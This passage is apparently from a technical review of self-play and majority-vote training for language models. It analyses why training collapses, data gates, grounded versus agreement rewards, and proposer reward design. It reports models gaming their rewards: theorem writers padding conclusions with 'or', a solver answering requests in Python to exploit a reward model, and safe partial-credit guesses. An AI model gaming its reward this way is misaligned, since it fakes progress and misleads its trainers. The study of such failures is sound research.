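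Contamination could also affect the work on cancellation. Wilson and colleagues report that 20 steps of training on votes corrected the majority answer on 13 of 66 hard MATH-500 problems, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. They checked that almost none of these problems were in their training set, but the model could have seen them in pretraining. Yan and colleagues found signs of contamination in the related Qwen3-8B. The comparison of update directions is less vulnerable because it scores the same responses in two ways, but the useful direction could still partly reflect better recall.

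### How cancellation breaks down

A constant answer is an error that all prompts share. If the model answers 1 to two questions whose correct answers are 8 and 15, rewarding both responses pushes it towards the same behaviour. Identical errors on ten prompts push it as hard as unrelated errors of the same size on a hundred. As the constant wins more votes, ρ_e rises and larger batches stop helping.

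The effects of wrong majority answers can cancel out across a batch early in training, even if training later collapses, because early mistakes are mostly specific to each question while useful habits are shared across questions. Training can go wrong once a bad habit is shared as widely as the good ones, so a low error rate isn't enough to make a reward safe.

Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from steps 3 to 11 had a slight common direction. The average cosine between errors from different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for the answer-key updates. If these values stayed constant, the accumulated error would level off at roughly 7% to 17% of the accumulated useful signal, depending on which of their measures of error size is used. That is probably too little to cause a collapse, so a collapse would require the errors to become more alike as the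 model changes. This would happen if the model gave the same answer to more and more questions.

Their experiment was too short to show whether this happens. It lasted 26 steps, and the last comparison of directions came at step 20, after 5,120 prompts. In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run with a different model, accuracy peaked after about 6,400 to 9,600 prompts.

By step 20, single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with training on majority votes and 26.2 points with training on real answers. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts had risen by only 2.6 points with votes, compared with 9.9 with real answers. Training on votes had made the model much more likely to give its most common answer on a single attempt, but had done much less to make that answer correct.

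Entropy also rose sharply after step 15 in the run with votes, as it did when the DAPO model collapsed. Wilson and colleagues did not analyse the cause. At step 20, the update based on the vote was still only 14° from the update based on the answer key. If the rise in entropy was an early sign of collapse, it came before any visible change in the direction of training.

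## What changes when the model also writes the tasks?

The majority-vote experiments above mostly used questions that people had written. Nearly all of those questions have a correct answer, and they stay the same while the model changes. When a model writes its own tasks, some may have no answer, and each update can change both the tasks it writes and how it answers them.

In *Survive or Collapse* (May 2026), Pu and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They argue that researchers have treated unstable self-play mainly as a reward design problem, but that which tasks enter training matters more.

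### A loop with three switches

Pu and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, and a pool of 32 small programming tasks. Each training step works as follows:

1. The proposer writes a Python program and an input for it.
2. The data gate accepts or rejects the task. Accepted tasks go into a pool, which holds up to 16,384 of them and drops the oldest first.
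3. The solver predicts the output of eight programs, some new and some from the pool, with 16 rollouts each.
4. GRPO updates the model using the rewards.

As in Absolute Zero, the gate runs each program twice and rejects it if it crashes or gives two different outputs. Each program has a ten-second limit. The gate does not check the solver's answer, so it does not affect which response to an accepted task earns a reward.

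The solver earns either a grounded reward, for matching Python's output, or an agreement reward, for matching the other rollouts in its group.

The proposer is rewarded for task difficulty, which the loop estimates from eight extra attempts by the solver. If the proposer is grounded, its reward depends on how often those attempts match the true output, but without grounding the reward can depend only on the solver's own answers.

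*R-Zero* (2025), a method for self-written mathematics questions, uses a simple ungrounded reward. The proposer receives 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for repetition, where p is the share of attempts that give the majority answer. The reward is highest when half the attempts give that answer and falls to zero when all of them do.

### What happened with and without the gate

Pu and colleagues ran the same combinations in Python and in a 15-operator toy language they designed as a control. The last column shows accuracy on 150 held-out toy-language problems, on which the untrained model scored about 53%.

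| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | Stable | Rose to about 60% |
| On | Ungrounded | Agreement | Stable | Rose to about 60% |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | Collapse | Stayed near 53% |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | Collapse | Stayed near 53% |
| Off | Ungrounded | Agreement | Collapse | Fell to 18% |
| Off | Grounded | Agreement | Fastest collapse of the two agreement runs | Fell below 53% |

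In Python, every training run with the gate on was stable and every run with it off collapsed, regardless of whether either role's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is sufficient for stability, and that no reward they tested is sufficient without one.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) summarises the study as showing that collapse is the default when either the gate or the grounding of the reward fails. The second row of the table contradicts this, because training with an agreement reward stayed stable behind a gate. The toy-language results in the third and fourth rows also contradict it, because the solver held its starting accuracy without a gate.

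The fully grounded run with a gate also improved in Python, where its accuracy on a mixed set of tests rose from about 31% to 62%. On problems like those in training, its accuracy reached 69% by step 500.

Some of that gain may have come from learning the answer format. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists a score of 55% for the same untrained model on CRUX-O, a benchmark that also involves predicting the outputs of short Python functions. The tests differ, but a model with that score can already predict many outputs correctly.

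The improvement in the toy language is less certain. A rise from 53% to 60% is ten or eleven extra problems out of 150, and each score has a standard error of about four percentage points. Both gated runs reached 60%, which makes a real improvement more likely. The fall to 18%, or 27 problems solved, is far too large to be chance.

### Two routes to collapse

When the solver is rewarded for agreement, its reward can rise while its accuracy falls. For example, a program might take the list [4, 7, 9, 2] and return the items from position 1 up to, but not including, position 3. Python counts positions from 0, so the correct output is [7, 9]. If 14 of 16 rollouts mistakenly include the item at position 3 and answer [7, 9, 2], the majority vote rewards those 14, which makes the mistake more common. The same feedback loop occurs with human-written questions.

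A grounded solver can't earn a reward this way, because its answer is checked against Python's output. Without a gate, though, that output may be impossible to work out. Suppose a program randomly returns "heads" or "tails". If the recorded run returned "heads", every rollout that guessed "heads" earns a reward, and the update reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess.

Such a program can also steadily reward the proposer, because the solver will fail about half the time however good the solver becomes. Ordinary programs become easier as the solver improves and so earn the proposer less, which gives the unpredictable ones a growing advantage. Pu and colleagues argue that contaminated tasks change what the proposer writes next, and that this amplifies the noise.

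That feedback may explain why noisy rewards did so much damage here. Wilson and colleagues analyze random reward errors at a fixed rate and find that they merely weaken the update when the rate is below one half. But a proposer that keeps finding unpredictable programs can raise the error rate until little useful signal remains.

Even so, a lack of useful signal should only stop a model from improving, so something else is needed to make it worse than it was at the start. The noise could have a consistent side effect, perhaps favouring short guesses over careful reasoning, since reasoning doesn't help to predict a coin toss. This is a conjecture, but anyone with the training records could test it by checking whether responses got shorter during training.

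### What the toy language rules out

A toy-language task is an expression with two whole-number inputs. For example, MAX(ADD(x, y), MUL(x, y)) returns the larger of the sum and the product, so with x = 2 and y = 3 the output is 6. The 15 operators cover arithmetic, comparisons and a simple if-then-else rule. Every valid expression has exactly one output for each pair of inputs, which is always a whole number.

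The gate for this language evaluates each expression on a grid of 25 input pairs, with x and y each running from −2 to 2. It rejects the expression if it is undefined for any pair. For example, DIV(x, y) fails because the grid includes y = 0.

Pu and colleagues chose the language to remove three features of Python that might have caused the collapses:

- familiarity with Python from pretraining
- outputs that are ambiguous, or that a model can write in more than one way, such as 1 and 1.0
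- noise from running the code, such as timeouts and random results

Both ungated agreement runs still collapsed, so the collapse doesn't require any of the three. The gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy was smaller than in Python, which Pu and colleagues attribute to the restricted outputs.

The ungated runs with a grounded solver did not collapse, so collapse seems to require at least one of the three features. Pu and colleagues single out ambiguity, arguing that a deterministic interpreter already does what the gate would do. The toy language removes all three features at once, so the runs don't isolate ambiguity, although it is the most natural explanation. Isolating it would require adding a random operator to the toy language and changing nothing else.

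They also overstate how thoroughly the language removes prior knowledge. They say Qwen3-4B-Base had never been trained on this notation, yet it solved 53% of the harder problems from the start. It could already do arithmetic, and the operator names are ordinary abbreviations. The control removes learned patterns specific to Python code, but the model still starts with much relevant knowledge, which could well affect whether its first majority answers are right.

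### The Grounded Proposer Paradox

With the gate off and the solver trained on agreement, the Python run with a grounded proposer collapsed sooner than the one with an ungrounded proposer. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. One would expect grounding the proposer to help, because at least one of the two roles would then depend on true outputs.

Their explanation is that a grounded proposer concentrates training on clean tasks, meaning tasks with a definite output. The solver's rollouts can quickly converge on one answer to a clean task. They are more likely to scatter when a task has no definite output, and a scattered vote doesn't consistently reinforce any answer. Clean tasks would then be the fastest path to complete but false agreement.

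The first half of this is plausible. The second half has a gap, because rollouts can agree quickly on a correct answer. If most rollouts correctly answer [7, 9], training on the majority vote makes the solver more accurate. In Hwang and Hwang's idealised model, with little exploration, the first majority answer wins whether it is right or wrong. Cleaner tasks might speed up that process, but they don't determine whether the winning answer is right.

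A second explanation is the proposer's choice of clean tasks. In the example above, 14 rollouts gave the same wrong answer and two gave the right one, so the success rate was 12.5%. Absolute Zero's formula would give a grounded proposer a reward of 0.875 for this task, close to the maximum. R-Zero's formula would give an ungrounded proposer only 0.25, because 87.5% of the rollouts agree.

The grounded proposer therefore has a strong incentive to write more tasks on which the solver is confidently wrong. These tasks are useful when the solver is rewarded for matching true outputs, because it can learn from its mistakes, but they are especially harmful when it is rewarded for agreement, because each one reinforces a mistake. An ungrounded proposer has a weaker incentive to write them, since its reward doesn't distinguish confident mistakes from confident successes.

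| Solver's 16 answers | Grounded proposer earns (Absolute Zero) | Ungrounded proposer earns (R-Zero) | Effect of the solver's agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 right, 2 share a wrong answer | 0.125 | 0.25 | Reinforces the right answer |
| 8 right, 8 share a wrong answer | 0.5 | 1 | Depends on how the tie breaks |
| 2 right, 14 share a wrong answer | 0.875 | 0.25 | Reinforces the wrong answer |

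The formulas in this table come from two other systems and may differ in detail from those Pu and colleagues used. But any proposer reward that rises as the solver's true accuracy falls creates the same incentive.

If clean tasks are the problem, clean tasks chosen without regard to the solver's mistakes should also cause a fast collapse. If the selection of mistakes is the problem, such tasks should be fairly safe. The gated run with an ungrounded proposer and an agreement reward comes close to testing this. Every task in it was clean, its proposer had no access to true outputs, and it stayed stable, which favours the second explanation.

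The toy language results add little support for the paradox. Both ungated agreement runs fell below their starting accuracy, but it was the run with the ungrounded proposer that fell to 18%. This doesn't refute the Python finding, which concerns how fast accuracy falls rather than how far, but it does suggest that the size of the effect, and perhaps its direction, depends on the tasks.

### If clean tasks are dangerous, why does the gate help?

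The paradox and the main result are hard to reconcile. Pu and colleagues say that clean tasks speed up false agreement, but their gate, which admits only clean tasks, prevents false agreement. If a grounded proposer did fill the pool with clean tasks, the pool would be much like a gated one, and training should have been equally stable.

The ungated pool may have contained too many invalid tasks. A grounded proposer can write mostly valid programs and still produce some invalid ones, and Pu and colleagues found that even a small share of invalid tasks passing the gate affected training. But in that case the invalid tasks would be causing the damage, and the valid ones would at most be contributing to it.

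Invalid tasks could do this even though a few wrong majorities on valid tasks could not. A program that crashes has no output to predict, so the solver's rollouts can agree only by convention, for example by always answering "None" or "error". The same convention works for every broken program, so the errors reinforce each other across prompts instead of cancelling. Once the solver has learned this convention, it may start to use it on working programs too.

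A gate would block this process before it starts. Among the tasks that pass it, the right answer differs from program to program, so no single convention fits them all. The majority answer is also likely to be right fairly often, since the untrained model can get 55% on CRUX-O. Rewarding agreement would then mostly reinforce correct predictions.

This account explains the gate but not the paradox, because a grounded proposer that wrote fewer broken programs should have delayed the collapse. Selecting confident mistakes can explain the paradox, and both processes may have contributed. Measuring how often the majority was right in each run, separately for valid and invalid tasks, would show how much each process contributed.

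The most revealing run would combine a gate with a grounded proposer and an agreement solver. All its tasks would be clean, and the proposer would still have an incentive to find the solver's mistakes. Neither gated run in the toy language tested this pairing, since one used true outputs for both roles and the other used them for neither.

The size of the task pool may also matter. Late in the fully grounded run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, mainly because few were at the right level of difficulty for the solver. With eight prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, that is about one new task per step, so the solver mostly practised on old ones. Majority-vote training was more stable with small sets of questions in He and colleagues' experiments. If the gated agreement run also had a small pool, some of its stability may have come from the small number of tasks rather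 than their quality.

Errors cancelling within each batch is a less likely explanation. Each step used only eight tasks, and Wilson and colleagues found that the useful shared direction dominates only beyond a few dozen prompts. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong, their errors are unrelated, and each error is as large as a useful contribution. Given the alignment that Wilson and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B-Base on prompts with correct majorities, the misdirection would be about 59% as large as the useful signal with eight prompts and 25% as large with 256. Errors could still cancel over many steps, but only if they differed from step to step.

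### What the gate takes from outside the model

Pu and colleagues correctly describe the reward in the gated agreement run as having no access to true answers, but the run did have outside help. A Python check ran every program twice and removed those without a definite output. The solver never received the outputs, but it trained only on questions that this check had found answerable.

For this reason, the result shows only that a check on the tasks can sometimes replace a check on the answers, not that a model can train safely on its own judgement alone. This would be most useful where testing whether a question makes sense is easier than answering it. Output prediction isn't such a case, because running a program to validate it also reveals the answer, so developers who have the gate could use the grounded reward with almost no extra computation.

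Mathematics problems written in ordinary language can't be checked by running a program twice, so R-Zero relies on votes instead. It trains two copies of a model, one as proposer and one as solver, and keeps a question only if the share of the solver's answers that match the majority answer is close enough to one half. This removes questions that are too easy and many that are too confusing for the answers to agree.

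Removing the filter lowered the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 49.1 to 47.4 on mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 on general reasoning. But training was unstable even with the filter. The mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over 45 solver steps, then dropped to 46.5 by step 60. Pu and colleagues used the same base model, but their filter relied on an executor instead of the model's own answers.

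The labels also became less accurate. Using GPT-4o as the judge, *R-Zero* found that 79% of the majority answers were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Most of this decline came from harder questions. The first-round solver scored 59% on the first set of questions and 47% on the third, while the third-round solver did better on that third set, scoring 50.5%.

*Learning What to Practice* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When the proposer explored freely, the accuracy of the majority answers fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. The average mathematics score peaked at 69.5% in the third round, then fell to 68.0% by the seventh.

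As the solver improves, a proposer that targets difficult questions moves on to ones where the solver's votes are less reliable. Fixed questions don't have this problem. An executor-based gate doesn't prevent it, because a program can be valid and still be too hard for the majority to get right.

Falling label accuracy explains only part of the decline. In another *R-Zero* analysis, with Gemini as the judge, the smallest model started to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the four-billion-parameter model was still improving at 48.8%. The paper suggests that loss of diversity and amplified biases also contribute.

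When R-Zero used one model to both write and solve questions, performance peaked in the first round. Labels were also less accurate at every stage than with separate models, starting at 63.4% compared with 71.0%. The paper hypothesizes that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but Python determines the answers, so overconfidence can't corrupt them.

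These failures were much milder than the collapse to a single answer. Even at step 60, the four-billion-parameter R-Zero model was well above its starting score. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on nine mathematics and general reasoning tests. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 41.9 before training, 48.2 with R-Zero and 46.9 with Absolute Zero. The comparison between the two methods is loose, because the Absolute Zero figures come from another paper and that method trains only on code. Still, a model can make substantial early gains on self-written tasks without an executor.

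### Is a gate sufficient?

Agreement rewards can lead to collapse even when the tasks are well posed, which counts against the claim that a gate is sufficient. Shafayat and colleagues saw collapse on human-written competition problems. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 7,500 human-written problems from the MATH collection and found that the models eventually gave the same final answer across whole batches. In both experiments, people had already screened the problems as a strict gate would.

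Pu and colleagues could reply that a self-play loop has a protection that fixed datasets lack, since it adjusts task difficulty to the solver. Training on easier questions did delay or prevent collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments. But in that case, valid tasks alone would not be enough to prevent collapse, because their difficulty would also matter.

A task can also be valid without being useful. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, agree with Pu and colleagues that the data matter more than adjustments to the reward, but their standard is stricter because they want each round to contain more structure that the model can learn. They describe proposers that drift towards programs that return their input. Such a program always passes the gate and has an unambiguous output, but it produces no update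 once all the solver's rollouts are correct, so a gate can keep training stable while the model learns nothing.

In other subjects, the reward can be the main problem even when the tasks have definite answers. *PhysEvolve* (2026) examined a simple form of self-play in a physics simulator, where predictions earned partial credit for being close. When the model had to predict how a scene would develop, its average reward was 0.373, although none of its predictions was exactly right in 100 rounds. On two other types of task, its average rewards were 0.664 and 0.787, but its exact accuracy was below 7%. The model had learned safe guesses, such as saying that objects started at rest or choosing the middle option from a range of values. Checking that the tasks were valid would not have removed the incentive to guess this way. Pu and colleagues tested rewards for exact matches and for agreement,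 so their finding that reward design is secondary may not extend to rewards with partial credit.

The runs were also short. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps with eight tasks per step, or 5,600 tasks counting repeats. After that many questions, accuracy was still rising in Shafayat and colleagues' run on competition problems, and He and colleagues' most stable run was still far from collapse. The tasks and models differ, so these numbers don't predict when a gated run would fail. But some other runs collapsed only after more than 5,600 tasks, so a gated agreement run that is stable at that point could still collapse later.

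The ungated runs collapsed within the same 700 steps, so the gate at least delays collapse by a useful margin. Showing that it prevents collapse would require continuing the gated agreement run for several times as long, with enough new tasks to keep the solver's rollouts from settling on answers to old ones.

The comparison also rests on one run per combination and a single four-billion-parameter model. The contrast between gated and ungated training appears in several runs and in two languages, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The Grounded Proposer Paradox, however, depends on the difference in timing between two Python runs, and the order in which they fail could change with the random seed. Repeating those two runs with several seeds and another model would show whether the paradox is general.

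## Can the task writer exploit its reward even when every answer is checked?

A proof checker or a Python executor can stop the solver from earning reward for wrong answers, but it can't ensure that the tasks are worth solving. The proposer is supposed to write tasks that teach the solver something useful. Usefulness takes a lot of compute to measure, so most systems instead reward the proposer for difficulty, which they estimate from how often the solver succeeds. Difficulty is only a proxy for usefulness, and a proposer can raise this reward with worthless tasks. This can happen even when the solver's reward is grounded, unlike the Grounded Proposer Paradox that Pu and colleagues reported.

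### Difficulty in place of usefulness

Let s be the share of the solver's attempts at a task that succeed. *Absolute Zero* uses 1 − s as the proposer's reward. *R-Zero* rewards the proposer most when s is one half, but it counts an attempt as successful if the attempt matches the majority answer. A third formula is the variance of the solver's results, scaled to peak at 1. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains a model on questions about videos, uses a version of this formula.

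| Proposer's reward | Never solved | 1 in 8 | 2 in 8 | 4 in 8 | 7 in 8 | Always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − s, or zero if s is 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 − 2 × (distance of s from ½) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4s(1 − s) | 0 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.44 | 0 |

Suppose a solver can't yet prove an inequality about the sides a, b and c of a triangle, and the proposer writes two practice theorems. One is the same inequality with the added assumption that a ≤ b ≤ c, which would settle one case of the full proof. The other is unrelated to triangles, and its conclusion is four statements joined by "or", only one of which is provable. A proof needs to establish only one of them, so a solver that picks one at random will succeed about a quarter of the time.

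If the solver proves each theorem in two of eight attempts, both theorems earn 0.75 under the first and third formulas and 0.5 under the second. The formulas don't all give their highest reward at the same difficulty, but all three depend only on s, so none can reward a theorem for being useful. The proposer can also adjust the difficulty of the useless theorem by adding or removing statements, which is much easier than finding a useful theorem at the right level.

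*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes a similar objection to using R-Zero's formula when models are learning to use tools. The formula measures how uncertain the solver is, but a question that makes the solver uncertain may not need a tool.

### The theorem writer that learned to use "or"

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, observed this problem in Lean, a formal language in which a compiler checks every step of a proof. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, tries to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems, which range from school mathematics to undergraduate level. Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs, act as the solver, the proposer and a judge called the guide. Each round has four steps:

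1. For every target that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer reads the target and writes a simpler, related theorem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and the compiler checks them.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proved in no more than half of its attempts.
4. The proposer's reward is (1 − s) multiplied by the guide's score. It is zero if the solver never succeeded, or if the solve rate was among the top 30% in the batch.

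The guide rates a new theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. It also gives 1 for redundancy if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions, and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. In other cases,

score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 8. In the triangle example, the guide might give the useful theorem 4 for relevance and 0 for both complexity and redundancy. Its score would be 7 and the proposer's reward 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. The rubric gives a conclusion made of several unrelated alternatives the highest complexity rating, so the other theorem would earn nothing.

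Bailey and colleagues then removed the guide, leaving 1 − s as the whole reward. After about four million generated responses, the proposer began to produce many more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove, but their quality collapsed. Eventually, more than 80% had conclusions joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. Their conclusions also became nearly ten times as long as the targets'. With the guide, both measures stayed close to the targets' levels.

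### How much the bad tasks cost

The guide had a smaller effect on the solver than the change in the tasks might suggest. Bailey and colleagues tracked the share of targets the solver had proved at least once and fitted a curve to estimate where it would level off. The estimate was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, a difference of about 53 theorems. When they refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the estimate had a standard deviation of 1.1%, so the gap is weak evidence by itself, but the solver with the guide was ahead throughout training.

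A theorem stays in this count once the solver has proved it, so a proposer that starts writing useless theorems late in training can stop the count from rising but can't lower it. Some of the unguided solver's success came before the collapse.

Two other variants help to show what mattered:

- With a frozen proposer, the solver did better than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets, but worse than with a trained, unguided proposer. It soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the frozen proposer could write.
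- With a proposer that saw no targets and had no guide, the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the proposer wrote many difficult theorems.

The unguided proposer that saw the targets helped considerably, so showing it what the solver needed to prove seems to have mattered more than judging the results.

The full method's estimated limit was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. After 6.3 million generations, the solver had proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did with four attempts per target. The full method also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning had failed to prove in four million generations, although it used eight million.

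### When every attempt is the same

The proposer's reward also depends on the solver's attempts varying. If the solver writes nearly the same proof of a theorem every time, it will either always succeed or always fail, and every formula in the table above gives zero in both cases.

Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The solver's entropy fell quickly, most solve rates moved to 0 or 1, and the proposer had almost no reward to learn from. The fitted limit was essentially the same as for CISPO without a proposer. Entropy stayed stable with the objective in step 3, which leaves out theorems the solver usually proves.

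Self-play in code shows a similar loss of variety. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that entropy fell during Absolute Zero training, but more slowly when only the solver was learning. The paper suggests that training both roles doubles the pressure on the shared model.

### Could the proposer exploit the guide?

The guide is a frozen language model, and Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise and then fall when they optimised against a fixed learned judge. The guide's average score was high throughout, but that would also happen if the proposer had found theorems that the guide overrated. The short conclusions aren't independent evidence either, since the rubric rewards them directly. The best evidence against serious exploitation is that the solver kept proving new targets.

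The scoring formula leaves the proposer some room to exploit its reward. A clearly stated theorem with no connection to the target can score 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, half the maximum. If the solver proves it once in eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875 × 4 = 3.5. The proposer earns the same amount for a directly useful theorem with a score of 7 if the solver proves it in four of eight attempts.

Bailey and colleagues developed the rubric by inspecting theorems from a long test run and telling the guide to penalize the flaws they found, which protects against exploits people have already noticed. They expect a frozen guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the kinds of theorem that help will change as the solver improves.

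A related experiment shows that a fixed judge can miss a loss of variety in the tasks. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a task writer against a small classifier that predicted whether a solver would succeed in one to three out of eight attempts. For one three-billion-parameter solver, the share of coding tasks that were actually in this range rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. But after training, about 74% of the tasks were about sorting, while the most common topic before training had accounted for 32%.

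The classifier judged one task at a time, so it couldn't penalise repetition. Using the lower score from two classifiers reduced the concentration only to 69%, though it helped more with a larger solver, where the concentration fell from 67% to 54%. Bailey and colleagues' guide also judges theorems individually, but their proposer has to respond to many different targets, which probably makes this narrowing less likely.

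### Ambiguous, repetitive and impossible tasks

R-Zero has no outside check on its answers, so its proposer can also earn reward by writing ambiguous questions. If a question has two reasonable readings and the solver's answers split evenly between them, the proposer earns the maximum reward of 1. The filter keeps the question because it accepts any question on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers match the majority. Ambiguity may have contributed to the fall in R-Zero's label accuracy, although harder questions explain most of it.

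The smaller models that *R-Zero* tested started to decline even sooner than the four-billion-parameter one. The 0.6-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score peaked at 27.4% after 15 solver steps and had fallen to 25.2% after 60. The 1.7-billion-parameter model peaked at about step 30.

A proposer can also earn reward easily by writing many versions of one suitable question. To discourage this, R-Zero subtracts a penalty from each question's reward equal to the share of the batch that closely resembles it. If a quarter of the batch are near-copies of one another, each loses 0.25. Removing the penalty lowered the four-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by 3.3 points, nearly twice the loss from removing the filter.

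However, the penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can repeat the same kinds of question from one round to the next, as *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) points out. In *OCNR*, Lee, Nam and colleagues (2026) observed this repetition, and they attribute the rise and fall of self-play performance to it. Their method trains a detector on the problems already used and penalises the proposer for writing similar ones. This prevented the decline in their mathematics and coding experiments.

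The detector works on the solver's internal representations of problems. Comparing the wording alone could miss questions that look different but repeat the same underlying patterns, which *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) calls a "diversity illusion".

A proposer can do even more damage if its reward sets no minimum solve rate. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write and follow instructions, with a learned reward model scoring the responses. The proposer's reward was the negative of the solver's average reward, which was highest when the solver failed completely. After 1,000 iterations, the proposer wrote a prompt asking for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a 12-litre scuba tank.

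Some runs eventually degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". The solver also learned to exploit one reward model by answering most requests in Python, even when code clearly didn't help.

To fix this, they had the starting model score each exchange on seven criteria, such as whether the instruction was clear and the response useful, and added this score to both roles' rewards. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. In their main comparison, which used a different reward model, the extra score raised the win rate against the starting model from 40.1% to only 40.6%, so it probably helps mainly by preventing training from breaking down.

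### A target that keeps moving

A proposer can also miss the right difficulty without exploiting anything, because the solver changes after the proposer has learned what it finds hard. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, analyse this with a model in which the solver has ability φ and a question has difficulty τ. The chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−(φ − τ)))

and the proposer's reward is highest when this is one half, which happens when τ = φ.

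Suppose the solver's ability φ is 0 and the proposer writes questions with a difficulty of 0.2. The solver succeeds 45% of the time, so the proposer learns to write slightly easier questions, with a difficulty of 0.1. Meanwhile, training raises the solver's ability to 0.5. The solver would now succeed on 57% of the old questions but succeeds on 60% of the new ones, so the proposer's update has moved the success rate further from its target.

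Fan and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the questions' difficulty lies between the solver's old and new abilities and the proposer takes a small enough step. They call it a structural instability. But the theorem covers only one update, and the proposer's next update will point in the right direction unless the solver overtakes it again. The range of difficulties where the problem occurs also shrinks if the solver improves in smaller steps. The model therefore explains why a proposer might lag behind, but not why a whole system would collapse.

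Fan and colleagues also reran R-Zero and tested each round's solver on every round's questions, scoring them against answers from a stronger model. The fourth proposer's questions were easier than the third's for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again. On questions from their own round, the solvers' average accuracy was about 44%, which they treat as another sign that the system had not settled at 50%.

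That figure is weaker evidence than the swings in difficulty. R-Zero aims for 50% agreement with the majority answer. Because some majority answers are wrong, the solver's accuracy would be below 50% even if the proposer hit its target exactly.

DARC trains the proposer first, against a fixed solver, so the proposer's target doesn't change as the solver learns. The proposer receives a document and a requested difficulty, and learns to write a question that matches both. It then writes the full set of questions, and the solver trains on them from easy to hard. The answer labels come from votes by a copy of the solver that can read the document.

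On nine benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 52.2% with DARC and 48.2% with R-Zero. This gain can't all be attributed to separating the two stages, because DARC also uses 20,000 outside documents. SPICE, which uses documents but trains the proposer and solver together, reached 50.2%. When Fan and colleagues replaced DARC's trained proposer with an ordinary Qwen3-4B model, the mathematics average fell by only 1.2 points and the general reasoning average by 1.4.

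### Is there anything left to learn?

Liu and colleagues argue that better rewards can't fix self-play by themselves, because the system may run out of things to learn. They divide the information in a set of tasks into structure that a model can learn and randomness that it can't. Formally, they look for the model P, within fixed limits on size and computation, that minimises

(length of P) + E[log 1/P(X)]

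where X is the training data. The length of the best model measures the learnable structure, which they call epiplexity. The second term measures what the model still can't predict. A program that returns its input scores low on both. A program that tosses a coin has plenty of randomness but almost nothing to learn.

To estimate epiplexity, Liu and colleagues train a model on the tasks and add up how much its prediction errors shrink between the first pass and the end of training. They applied this to nine iterations of Absolute Zero with a three-billion-parameter model. On abduction tasks, where the solver has to find an input that produces a given output, the solver's reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94, but epiplexity was about 49,000 bits in both the first and last iterations. This supports their warning that a rising reward doesn't mean the tasks contain more to learn.

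They also say that rewards rose for all three types of task, but in their figures the proposer's reward on abduction falls from −0.15 to −0.46. The solver was succeeding on almost everything, so the proposer was failing to find difficult tasks. That fits their diagnosis of a stalled system better than it fits reward hacking.

Their evidence that epiplexity fluctuates is harder to interpret. For induction tasks, where the solver writes a program from examples, five of the nine values were between 75,000 and 78,000 bits and the other four were between 458,000 and 475,000. The values for the other two task types also form two groups. Real changes in the tasks would probably have produced some values in between. The estimate depends on which training epoch gives the best overall score, so the jumps may come from a change in which epoch is chosen. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure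 is new and that learnable structure isn't always useful for the task.

They recommend bringing in outside information, increasing the model's capacity as training continues, and passing the solver's improvements on to the proposer. The Lean experiments support the first recommendation. An unguided proposer helped when it could see human-written problems the solver had not solved, but not when it had to invent theorems from nothing.

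### Rewarding tasks for where they move the solver

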